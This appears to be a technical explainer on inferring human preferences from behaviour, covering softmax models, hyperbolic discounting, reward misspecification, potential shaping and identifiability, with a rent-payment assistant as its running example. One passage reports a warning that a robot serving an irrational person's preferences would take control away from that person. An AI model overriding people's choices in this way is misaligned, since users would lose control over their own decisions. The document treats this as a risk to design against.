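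Even the 55 percent score may be inflated, because about half the events in each log were synthetic, and the researchers wrote some of them to express preferences that the survey had revealed. Removing these clues lowered scores by 3 to 6 points in the condition with the most information. But a perfect score may be impossible for any model, since people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

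For routine choices, a simple count of what the user accepted before can supply much of the information missing from a request. If a user asks for a cappuccino and six apps could order it, the request doesn't settle which app to use. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes a method that keeps a record on the user's device of how often they accepted each app, and uses the language model to check whether the request names a different one. The simplest version needs only two numbers per app, but it doesn't capture why the user prefers one app to another.

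The reason behind a preference matters when the assistant applies the preference somewhere new. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tests whether a model can apply an unstated preference in a setting that never appeared in the history. Its method keeps a single hypothesis about the user and revises it only after checking the revision against the history. This is efficient, but in the rent case the model would have to choose either the cushion or the salary as the explanation, even though the records support both. A correctly inferred preference can also be irrelevant. Someone who likes to pay the rent at the last moment may still want to repay a friend at once. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) therefore has the model decide whether to apply each inferred preference before it answers.

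### What people leave behind

People also leave evidence in the places where they live and work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact although the owner has been walking around the room for some time, so she probably cares about it.

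To turn this into a likelihood, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state:

P(state now | r) = Σ P(past actions and states ending in this state | r)

Suppose someone who doesn't care about a vase would leave it intact on half of their trips across the room, and someone who does care would do so on 99 percent. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is still intact is about 0.1 percent for the first person and 90 percent for the second. But if the vase stands in a corner that neither would cross, it survives in both cases, so we can't infer from its condition whether the person cares about it.

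Shah and colleagues found both results in small grid worlds. Their robot avoided the vase in the owner's path, but it broke one far from her route. When they withheld her starting point, the robot had to consider pasts in which she could have broken the distant vase, and it then avoided that one too. The robot also learned to harvest apples by seeing two in a basket, and it learned to put a battery in a toy train. A rule against changing anything would have prevented it from doing either. It also wrongly concluded from the missing battery that the owner disliked having batteries around.

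The robot's inference depends on how long it thinks the owner has been active. Two apples picked in a few minutes suggest that she wants apples, while two picked over a long period suggest that she hardly cares. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features. Without that model, the robot couldn't tell what people had caused from what would have happened anyway. For example, people want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there.

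The original method had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained a model to simulate backwards from the present and applied it to simulated robots with continuous movement. The system could learn to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot of it doing so, but the snapshot included the speed of every joint, and the system needed a simulator. Lindner and colleagues call this source of information "effectively free" because people have already done the work, but they don't expect it to replace other feedback. It can also mislead, since a messy room may belong to someone who is too busy to clean it.

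The user's bank balance is evidence of the same kind. If it has stayed above $500 for years, although ordinary spending could easily have taken it lower, the user probably likes to keep some money in reserve. If it falls to almost nothing before every payday, they are more likely to be waiting for their salary. Checking the balance could therefore distinguish two hypotheses that fit the payment dates equally well, without asking the user. This would not work for someone whose income is so high that their balance never gets low.

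### Using several sources together

If the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed, the assistant can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind of signal. This is often a reasonable approximation, but when one event produces several signals, such as a cancelled payment followed by a complaint about it, multiplying counts the same evidence twice. Some sources would also leave more ambiguity than others even with unlimited data, so the mix that is easiest to collect isn't always enough.

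Independence also fails when people choose which kind of signal to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every available correction led through lava, the person switched it off. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad and made better choices later. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a learner that assumed a deliberate choice did considerably worse.

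The rent assistant faces this problem if its app has one button to cancel a payment and another to postpone it. A user who cancels might object to the payment itself, or might not have noticed the second button.

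## Modelling how people's behaviour reflects what they want

A user who cancels a rent payment may have a reason the assistant can't see, or may have pressed the wrong button. The softmax choice model can describe both users, and researchers who rely on it often don't say which one they mean. The difference matters because a good assistant would respect the reason but correct the mistake.

### Unseen reasons and mistakes

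Take again the person who picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and let β be 1, so that A appears to be worth 1 more than B. Econometricians follow McFadden in attributing the other 27 percent to influences that the observer misses. In the version for sequences of decisions that Rawat and Rust present, the person always picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ε(a)

where Q(s, a) is the action's visible value, including its effect on later rewards, and ε(a) is a passing influence that only the person can see. If these influences are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale σ, the β of the softmax formula is 1/σ.

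Machine-learning researchers usually leave ε out. Some treat the 27 percent as mistakes. Others assume that people value unpredictability for its own sake, so that at each step they try to maximise

expected reward + σ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

H is the *entropy* of the policy. It is zero when the person always does the same thing and highest when every action is equally likely. The best policy under this rule also follows the softmax formula with β equal to 1/σ.

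The formulas agree because a person with unseen reasons picks B only when the reason for B is strong. When they pick action a, ε(a) averages −σ log π(a|s), so rarer choices have stronger reasons behind them on average. Averaging this over the actions, weighted by how often each is picked, gives σH(π), which is the entropy bonus. In the example, σ is 1, so the unseen reason is worth 0.31 on average when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. Since A is visibly worth 1 and B is worth 0, the person gets 1.31 on average either way.

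An assistant that always chooses A raises the person's average reward from 0.73 to 1 if their choices of B were mistakes. If the person had reasons for choosing B, the assistant lowers the average from 1.31 to 1, because it overrides them exactly when B was better. Observing a thousand more choices of the same kind wouldn't show which case applies.

Someone who valued unpredictability would also lose 0.31, but Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They point to a more plausible interpretation by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which finding out which option is better takes effort and entropy measures that effort. If so, an assistant that already has the information could make the search unnecessary. The theory covers only a single decision. For a series of decisions, the analyst would also have to keep track of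 what the person has learned.

The interpretation of the noise also affects how much future options are worth. If the noise reflects unseen reasons that will keep arising, having many options tomorrow is useful. With σ at 1, ten equally good options are then worth about 2.3 more than one. If the noise consists only of mistakes, the ten are worth no more than one. Researchers use both versions in inverse reinforcement learning, and can infer different rewards from the same behaviour depending on which they use.

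Econometricians usually assume that the unseen influences are independent from one step to the next, mainly to keep the computation manageable, but real reasons often last. Saving for a deposit may lead a user to pay the rent late every month for a year, and an analyst who treats the twelve late payments as independent will be too confident that the user values lateness itself. A good fit doesn't rule out this error, because in a single environment the softmax model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, whatever produced it. With σ at 1, setting the reward for each action to log π(a|s) reproduces the policy.

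### Errors that lean one way

Many human errors are systematic. A well-studied one is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures how impatient they are. Suppose k is 1 and someone can choose between a doughnut worth 10 and a salad worth 18 that comes one step later.

| Steps before the shop | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
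| 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |

The person plans to have the salad until they reach the shop, and then buys the doughnut. Ordinary discounting can't produce this reversal. With a discount factor γ, the salad is worth 1.8γ times as much as the doughnut at every distance, so whichever option looks better at the start still looks better at the counter.

Suppose an analyst watches many of these lunches at the counter and fits a softmax model that ignores the one-step delay, with β set to 1. The person buys the doughnut 73 percent of the time, so the analyst concludes that the doughnut is worth 1 more than the salad. The salad is actually worth 8 more than the doughnut, and watching more lunches makes the analyst more certain of the wrong answer.

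*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) puts this kind of inconsistency into the observation model. Its simulated people walk across a small map to lunch. Alice is *naive*, meaning that she expects to stick to her plans. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, meaning that she foresees she would give in to temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

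Another doughnut shop was closer to where Alice started, and someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would probably have gone there. Her route therefore provides evidence about her plan that her purchase doesn't. A similar case for the rent assistant would be a user who schedules a transfer to savings every payday and cancels it the day before.

Evans and colleagues computed a joint posterior over a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planning. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips and reached the cafe on a third, by Beth's roundabout route. The posterior probability that this person preferred the cafe was 0.59. Without time inconsistency, the model favoured doughnuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise. The researchers also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent of them judged that the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of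 error of 7 points. This nearly even split suggests that people don't simply count choices, but it's weak evidence that they take temptation into account.

Behaviour that looks like giving in to temptation can have other causes. When Evans and colleagues told participants nothing about what the walker knew or liked, participants explained the route by false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than by temptation. Perhaps Alice didn't know that the nearer shop was open, or liked the further one better. The explanations had a similar ranking in the posterior, because temptation fits Alice's route only if her preferences fall in a narrow range.

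That narrow range is useful once we know that temptation is the cause. In the example above, someone who plans on the salad three steps ahead and then buys the doughnut must value the salad at between 12.5 and 20. If they valued it less, they would never have planned on it, and if they valued it more, they would have resisted the doughnut. A perfectly consistent and patient person who eats the salad reveals only that they value it at more than 10. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied such effects in simulation. An analyst who knows what kind of bias a person has can sometimes learn more from them than from someone who acts optimally.

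Chan and colleagues found that an analyst who wrongly assumes softmax noise does much worse, both in randomly generated environments and in a driving task with a short-sighted driver. But in many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did far better than one who assumed softmax noise. This is encouraging because psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong each one is in a particular person.

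The strength, k, can also be a hidden variable. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) describes a machine that works alongside a person without knowing their k. When k is small, the hyperbola is almost flat and the person behaves consistently, so a single model covers both people who give in to temptation and people who don't. In the paper's simulations, people with a k of 2 or more abandoned their plans, while those with a k of 0.5 or less kept to them.

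All these models take the value before discounting as what the person really wants. We could instead take what the person wants at the counter, since the person choosing there is the one who eats the lunch. The choices are the same under either assumption, so the analyst has to decide which preference to treat as the error.

### How much a wrong model matters

Adding hyperbolic discounting corrects one error among many. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology, decision science and artificial intelligence. Every practical model will therefore be *misspecified*, meaning that it doesn't match how the data arise. Skalse writes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that researchers should probably give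 up on inverse reinforcement learning if slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. Its looser criterion for success is that the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and its stricter criterion is that both rank all policies in the same order.

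| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the looser standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None; the model fails even when it is correct |
| Softmax, with noise as mistakes | Any, if every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Softmax, with an entropy bonus | No simple description | A wrong σ |

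The result in the middle row is encouraging for many uses. Almost any pattern of mistakes will still let an analyst who assumes softmax noise learn which actions are best, as long as people take the best actions most often. The doughnut buyer doesn't meet this condition, because at the counter they usually choose the option that is worse for them.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. This is a problem in practice because psychologists' estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but their standards did not measure how close a ranking was to correct.

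Skalse and Abate tested that expectation two years later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large. The same is true of an arbitrarily small error in the assumed transition probabilities.

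The proof uses *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward without changing the policy. Here γ is the discount factor, Φ is the potential, and s and s′ are the current and next states. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95 and the analyst assumes 0.96. The analyst can't rule out an added term of 0.96Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but only 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would leave the real person's policy unchanged. The inferred reward may therefore be wrong by 0.01Φ(s′). Behaviour doesn't limit the size of Φ, and a potential of 1,000 gives an error of 10.

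Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when data are finite. They proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. For example, someone with very weak preferences chooses almost at random, so reversing those preferences barely changes what they do. Observing that they pick A 49.9 percent of the time instead of 50.1 percent would then reverse the inferred ranking. Acting on the reversed ranking does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm if they care strongly and choose very carelessly. The softmax model can't distinguish these two cases.

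Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, although they too began with a negative result. For any finite set of observed continuous actions, such as steering angles, they constructed a human policy that is extremely close to the assumed model but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. A person following this policy would be strongly drawn to exactly the actions in the dataset and behave as the model predicts everywhere else. They argue that such a person is unlikely to exist, because the person's behaviour would have to depend on which actions the analyst happened to record.

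They then proved a limit on the error for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true policy and the model

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices in the states they visit. The limit requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards, with curvature at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

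They showed that when the discount factor is wrong, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error. This bound can still be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 7.3, while guessing uniformly among the four actions would never give more than about 1.4.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. On small maps, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about the future. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some simulated players misjudged the engine and others were still learning to fly. In all these cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and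 trained a program to imitate them. As they blended this imitation into the assumed model, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

Blending in the imitation moves the model directly towards the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A researcher who improves a model by hand could fix one bias and introduce another. Each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, and the theory assumes that the data single out one reward function. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption and to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Two reward functions can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or very close and rank them in opposite orders.

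The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with enormous potentials that nobody would think likely, and a single bad case can defeat a guarantee. When only the landing pad's location is unknown, most of these bad cases disappear. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still in the set. So a rough model of human behaviour may be enough to learn how much a user dislikes overdraft fees, if the set already accounts for the other things they care about. It is much less reliable for discovering everything the user cares about.

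### Any behaviour fits any reward

The obvious next step is to learn the person's biases and preferences together from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate them. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if

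p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, in every state. Even then, for every reward function there is a planner that would produce π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. This problem differs from the usual ambiguity of rewards, which observers can reduce by watching an optimal person in many environments, because an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation may still not know which actions are mistakes.

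An assistant that can't rule out any reward function also can't guarantee that it will do little harm. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. For example, suppose the assistant makes a single choice between A and B, with rewards between −1 and 1. If it always picks A, its regret is 2 when A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. Tossing a fair coin lowers its worst-case regret to 1, and no other method does better.

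Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a rent payer |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | They have no preferences |
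| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake, and want only to act as they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | They always make the worst choice, and dislike everything they do |

These pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest pair that fits. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the pairs in the table. So each of them is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

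A fourth pair negates the correct reward function and changes the correct planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward before using it. The two changes cancel, so they produce exactly the same behaviour as the correct pair. The new pair describes a person as wanting the opposite of what they really want and pursuing it in exactly the wrong way. Its program is barely longer, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer the correct reward function to its opposite.

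Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic planner has to include many details of human bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to reproduce such differences and also classify them as errors. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians tend to explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

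### Which assumptions the argument needs

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the correct pair were as simple as the absurd ones, the analyst still couldn't tell which was right. The pair with the reversed reward would remain a problem either way.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the correct pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function, have short programs. This is reasonable, since designing the rigged language would require already knowing the correct pair.

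A more serious problem is that small differences in program length can change the odds greatly. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so if reversing the signs adds ten bits, the prior favours the correct reward by about 1,000 to 1. These odds are not evidence about the person, because the size and even the direction of the difference in length depend on which planner and which sign are easier to write in the chosen language.

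Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would not rule out a planner that ignores the reward function, since it takes about as long as the behaviour itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the second and third pairs in the table, which have very simple planners, and limiting only the reward function's complexity leaves the first. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the first pair in some states and the second in the rest, which would spread the complexity more evenly.

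The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour, so it may help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that she will lose. These goals are opposites, and both fit her call. If we could read her decision procedure, we might find that it calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, which would suggest that she wants the money. But we would still need to know which part of the procedure represents "likely to win", and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

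### Assumptions that could settle it

People regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as wanting something or making a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be derived from facts about what is.

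The softmax model already makes a strong assumption of this kind. Because β is positive, people in the model are more likely to choose what they prefer. This rules out the reversed reward, but also the true explanation for the doughnut buyer. A weaker assumption might do better. For example, the rent assistant could treat a user's choice as a guide to what they want only when the user had just seen the balance and the due date. This allows for mistakes in other circumstances, and designers can debate whether the assumption is right.

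The choice affects more than accuracy, because classifying behaviour as a mistake gives a machine a reason to override it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. A designer who wants users to keep control must therefore either include control among the things users value or limit what the machine may do.

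Another approach is to learn the planner on tasks where the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe Anderson and colleagues' study of professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further restrictions, they could then infer what the players believed about their chances from where they chose to serve.

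Known rewards rule out all four troublesome pairs on those tasks. For example, if tennis players are known to want to win, a planner that reverses the reward would wrongly predict that they try to lose. The analyst can then keep the planner and use it to infer unknown rewards on other tasks, as long as people make the same kinds of mistakes on both. They may not, since someone who plays tennis well can still be bad with money. The rewards assumed to be known can also be wrong, because a player may be trying out a new serve or going easy on a friend.

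In 2019, Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to learn biases, in a study that Skalse credits with pioneering the approach. They also considered starting with a planner close to softmax and letting it adapt to a biased person's behaviour over several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning general biases this way is difficult without prior knowledge. That fits the theorem, since starting near softmax already assumes something about how rational people are.

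Analysts could also use what people say about mistakes. When Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain the two walks in their own words, most of the explanations matched something in the model, such as a false belief, a preference or a temptation. One participant wrote of the doughnut shop that "the temptation was too much to fight". Remarks like this help analysts distinguish what a person wanted from what they did, which they can't do from the path alone. People constantly write such remarks in messages, diaries and novels, and language models have learned from much of this writing.

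These judgements are not all reliable. People tend to overlook their own biases, and what they say they value can change with the order of the questions. People from different cultures may also disagree about whether an act was a mistake, so an analyst has to decide whose judgement to use.

Formally, what people say is just more behaviour. A planner could produce "I shouldn't have bought that" from someone who is delighted with the doughnut and always reports the opposite of how they feel. To use the remark as evidence, an analyst has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. This is also a normative assumption, but people already make it about each other, and it is easier to defend than the assumption that they always choose what is best for them. If a user of the rent assistant cancels a transfer to savings and then writes "I did it again", the assistant has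 good reason to think the user wanted the transfer to go through.

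## What evidence from one environment can and cannot determine

Suppose an analyst has the correct observation model, in which people choose according to the softmax model with a known rationality parameter and discount factor. Suppose also that the record is long enough to give the exact probability of every action in every state. The record still doesn't determine the reward function, and a simple count shows how much is missing.

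### Counting the unknowns

In an environment with n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers, one for each action in each state. The policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. The policy therefore leaves one number per state in the reward function undetermined.

If the rent assistant distinguishes 1,000 states and two actions, pay and wait, it must infer 2,000 unknown rewards from 1,000 probabilities. A third action, such as paying half, would add 1,000 of each, so the gap would still be 1,000.

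The gap is much wider if the analyst also has to infer what people believe about the consequences of their actions. With 1,000 states and two actions, those beliefs add about two million unknown probabilities. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists often remove these unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities.

### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

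The count gives the size of the gap but not which reward functions fall into it. To find them, start with the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of arriving in state s′ and continuing from there. Under the softmax model, the probabilities of two actions a and b in the same state satisfy

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good either is. For each state s, subtracting any number Φ(s) from the values of all the actions there changes neither the differences between them nor the choice probabilities.

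We can now work out which rewards would produce these lower action values. Every option in s′ has lost Φ(s′), so V(s′) has also fallen by Φ(s′). Solving the first equation for the new reward gives

r′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − γ E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. Conversely, if two reward functions lead to the same policy, their action values can differ only by an amount that depends on the state, so one must be a shaped version of the other. The n potentials are the n free numbers from the count. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits this result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. Cao and colleagues later gave a version for machine learning.

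Shaping changes when a reward or penalty arrives. Suppose one user feels a loss of 30 while their account is overdrawn, and another feels a loss of 27 when they pay the rent early. If paying early always overdraws the account at the next step, for one step only, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the two users behave identically. A potential of −30 when the account is overdrawn and 0 otherwise turns the first user's reward function into the second's. If the bank then gives a one-off credit so that paying early no longer overdraws the account, the first user no longer has a reason to avoid paying early, but the second still does.

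### The locked door

A smaller example shows how much harm this can do. A person is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 0 in A and 10 in B.

| Action | True reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Move from A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 | 0 |
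| Move from B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |

Someone with the true rewards likes being in B, while someone with the shaped rewards loves walking into B, gets nothing from being there and hates walking out.

Under the true rewards, staying in B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so moving there from A is worth 9, while staying in A forever is worth 5. Under the shaped rewards, moving from A to B brings 9 immediately and nothing afterwards, and staying in A forever is again worth 5. A perfect planner therefore goes to B and stays there under either set of rewards. The softmax model also predicts the same behaviour under both. In the version with unseen reasons and σ at 1, the person stays 51 percent of the time in A and 81 percent of the time in B.

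Now suppose someone locks the door, so that trying to move from A leads back to A. The person's best option is to stay in A, which is worth 5. An agent that has learned the shaped rewards expects 9 for every push on the door, or 90 in total, so it pushes forever. It gets 0 instead of the 5 it could have had by staying. The shaped rewards fitted the old behaviour perfectly and caused no regret while the door was open, so checking fit and regret then would not have revealed the problem.

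### When a source is good enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether a source of evidence is good enough for a particular use. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data from the source would show if R were the true reward function. Let g(R) be what the analyst wants to compute, such as the best policy in some environment. The source is sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

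f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A source is sufficient for a use when the reward functions it can't distinguish always give the same answer in that use. The true and shaped rewards for the two rooms produce the same behaviour and lead to the same plan when the door is open, but they lead to different plans when it is locked. Behaviour with the door open is therefore sufficient for planning in that environment, but not for planning after someone locks the door.

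Clever processing can't make up for an insufficient source. Anything an analyst computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to many sources. They let rewards depend on the next state as well as the state and action, so walking through a door can have a different reward from finding it stuck. This allows a second kind of ambiguity, which I will call *redistribution*: raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another while keeping the average the same. In the table, an episode is a complete run from a starting state, and a clip is any stretch of consecutive steps.

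| Source, with unlimited data | Changes to the rewards that leave the data the same | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | Redistribution | Yes |
| Behaviour under either softmax model | Redistribution and any potential shaping | Yes |
| Behaviour of a perfect planner who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
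| Exact scores for whole episodes | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state | Yes |
| Softmax comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Yes |
| Softmax comparisons of clips | None | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Rescaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least rescaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Not always |
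| Error-free choices between gambles over episodes | Rescaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Yes |

None of these sources determines the reward for a step that can't happen in the environment. Sources based on whole episodes also leave out states that no episode can reach.

The perfect planner's behavior reveals little about the rewards. In the two rooms, staying in A could be worth any amount below 0.9 per step, even −100, and the planner would still go straight to B. This ambiguity is harmless if the analyst's own algorithm also finds the best policy. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, learning algorithms often don't find it, and then the ranking of the other policies matters too. A softmax chooser's mistakes give information about that ranking.

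Comparisons of clips are more informative than behaviour because a clip can stop partway. Shaping changes the total reward of a clip with m steps by

γᵐ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

because the potentials in between cancel. For a whole episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing. If all the episodes start in A, where the potential is 0, their totals don't change at all. Staying in A is worth 5 under both sets of rewards, and moving to B and staying there is worth 9 under both.

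One-step clips keep the first term. If a judge with a β of 1 compares a clip of someone staying in A with a clip of someone moving from A, they will prefer staying 62 percent of the time under the true rewards, but almost always prefer moving under the shaped rewards. A few such comparisons could have kept the agent from pushing on the locked door.

This works only if the judge scores just what happens within the clip. Many people would also favour a clip for ending in a nicer room. A judge who fully counts the value of where each clip ends is comparing action values, so their answers reveal no more about the potentials than behaviour does.

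### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

According to the table, a judge who makes softmax errors provides more information than one who makes no errors. An error-free judge reveals only the order of the options, while a softmax judge's error rate also shows how far apart they are.

The distances between the values of outcomes matter when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a commuter can take a train that always arrives on time, or a bus that is early half the time and late the other half. Being early is worth 1 and being late is worth 0, so the bus is worth 0.5 on average. The bus is better if being on time is worth 0.4, and the train is better if being on time is worth 0.6. An error-free judge ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, but a softmax judge with a β of 1 picks "on time" over "late" 60 percent of the time in the first case and 65 percent in the second.

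Reliably distinguishing 60 percent from 65 percent takes more than a thousand comparisons, so the advantage of noise is greatest when data are unlimited. The advantage also depends on the form of the noise. Someone who makes a mistake on one comparison in ten, however far apart the options are, picks "on time" 90 percent of the time in both cases, so their choices reveal only how they rank the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact softmax form. The result also assumes that β is known, because otherwise the comparisons would not determine the scale of the rewards.

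Better questions can supply the information that would otherwise come from the judge's errors. If an error-free judge chose between certainly being on time and a coin toss between early and late, one answer would show which is worth more to the commuter. Some environments allow comparisons that provide this kind of information without gambles. Skalse and colleagues construct one in which a single large reward exactly equals two smaller ones in a row, after discounting. An error-free judge is indifferent between them, which determines the ratio of the large reward to the smaller one. Another of their environments allows no such comparison, so the judge's answers can't reveal any change that preserves the order.

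### What a second source adds

Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either one alone if each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. For example, action values reveal shaping but not redistribution. Scores for whole episodes miss some forms of shaping but reveal redistribution, because the scorer sees which outcomes occurred.

Most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, however, so a second source often adds little. In the two rooms, combining behaviour with comparisons of whole episodes that start in A would still allow a potential of 10 in B. Including episodes that start in B could rule it out. Staying in B forever is worth 10 under the true rewards and 0 under the shaped ones, while the best episode from A is worth 9 under both. Asking the person which room they would rather start in would therefore distinguish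 the two sets of rewards. Their behaviour doesn't reveal this preference, because they never choose where they start.

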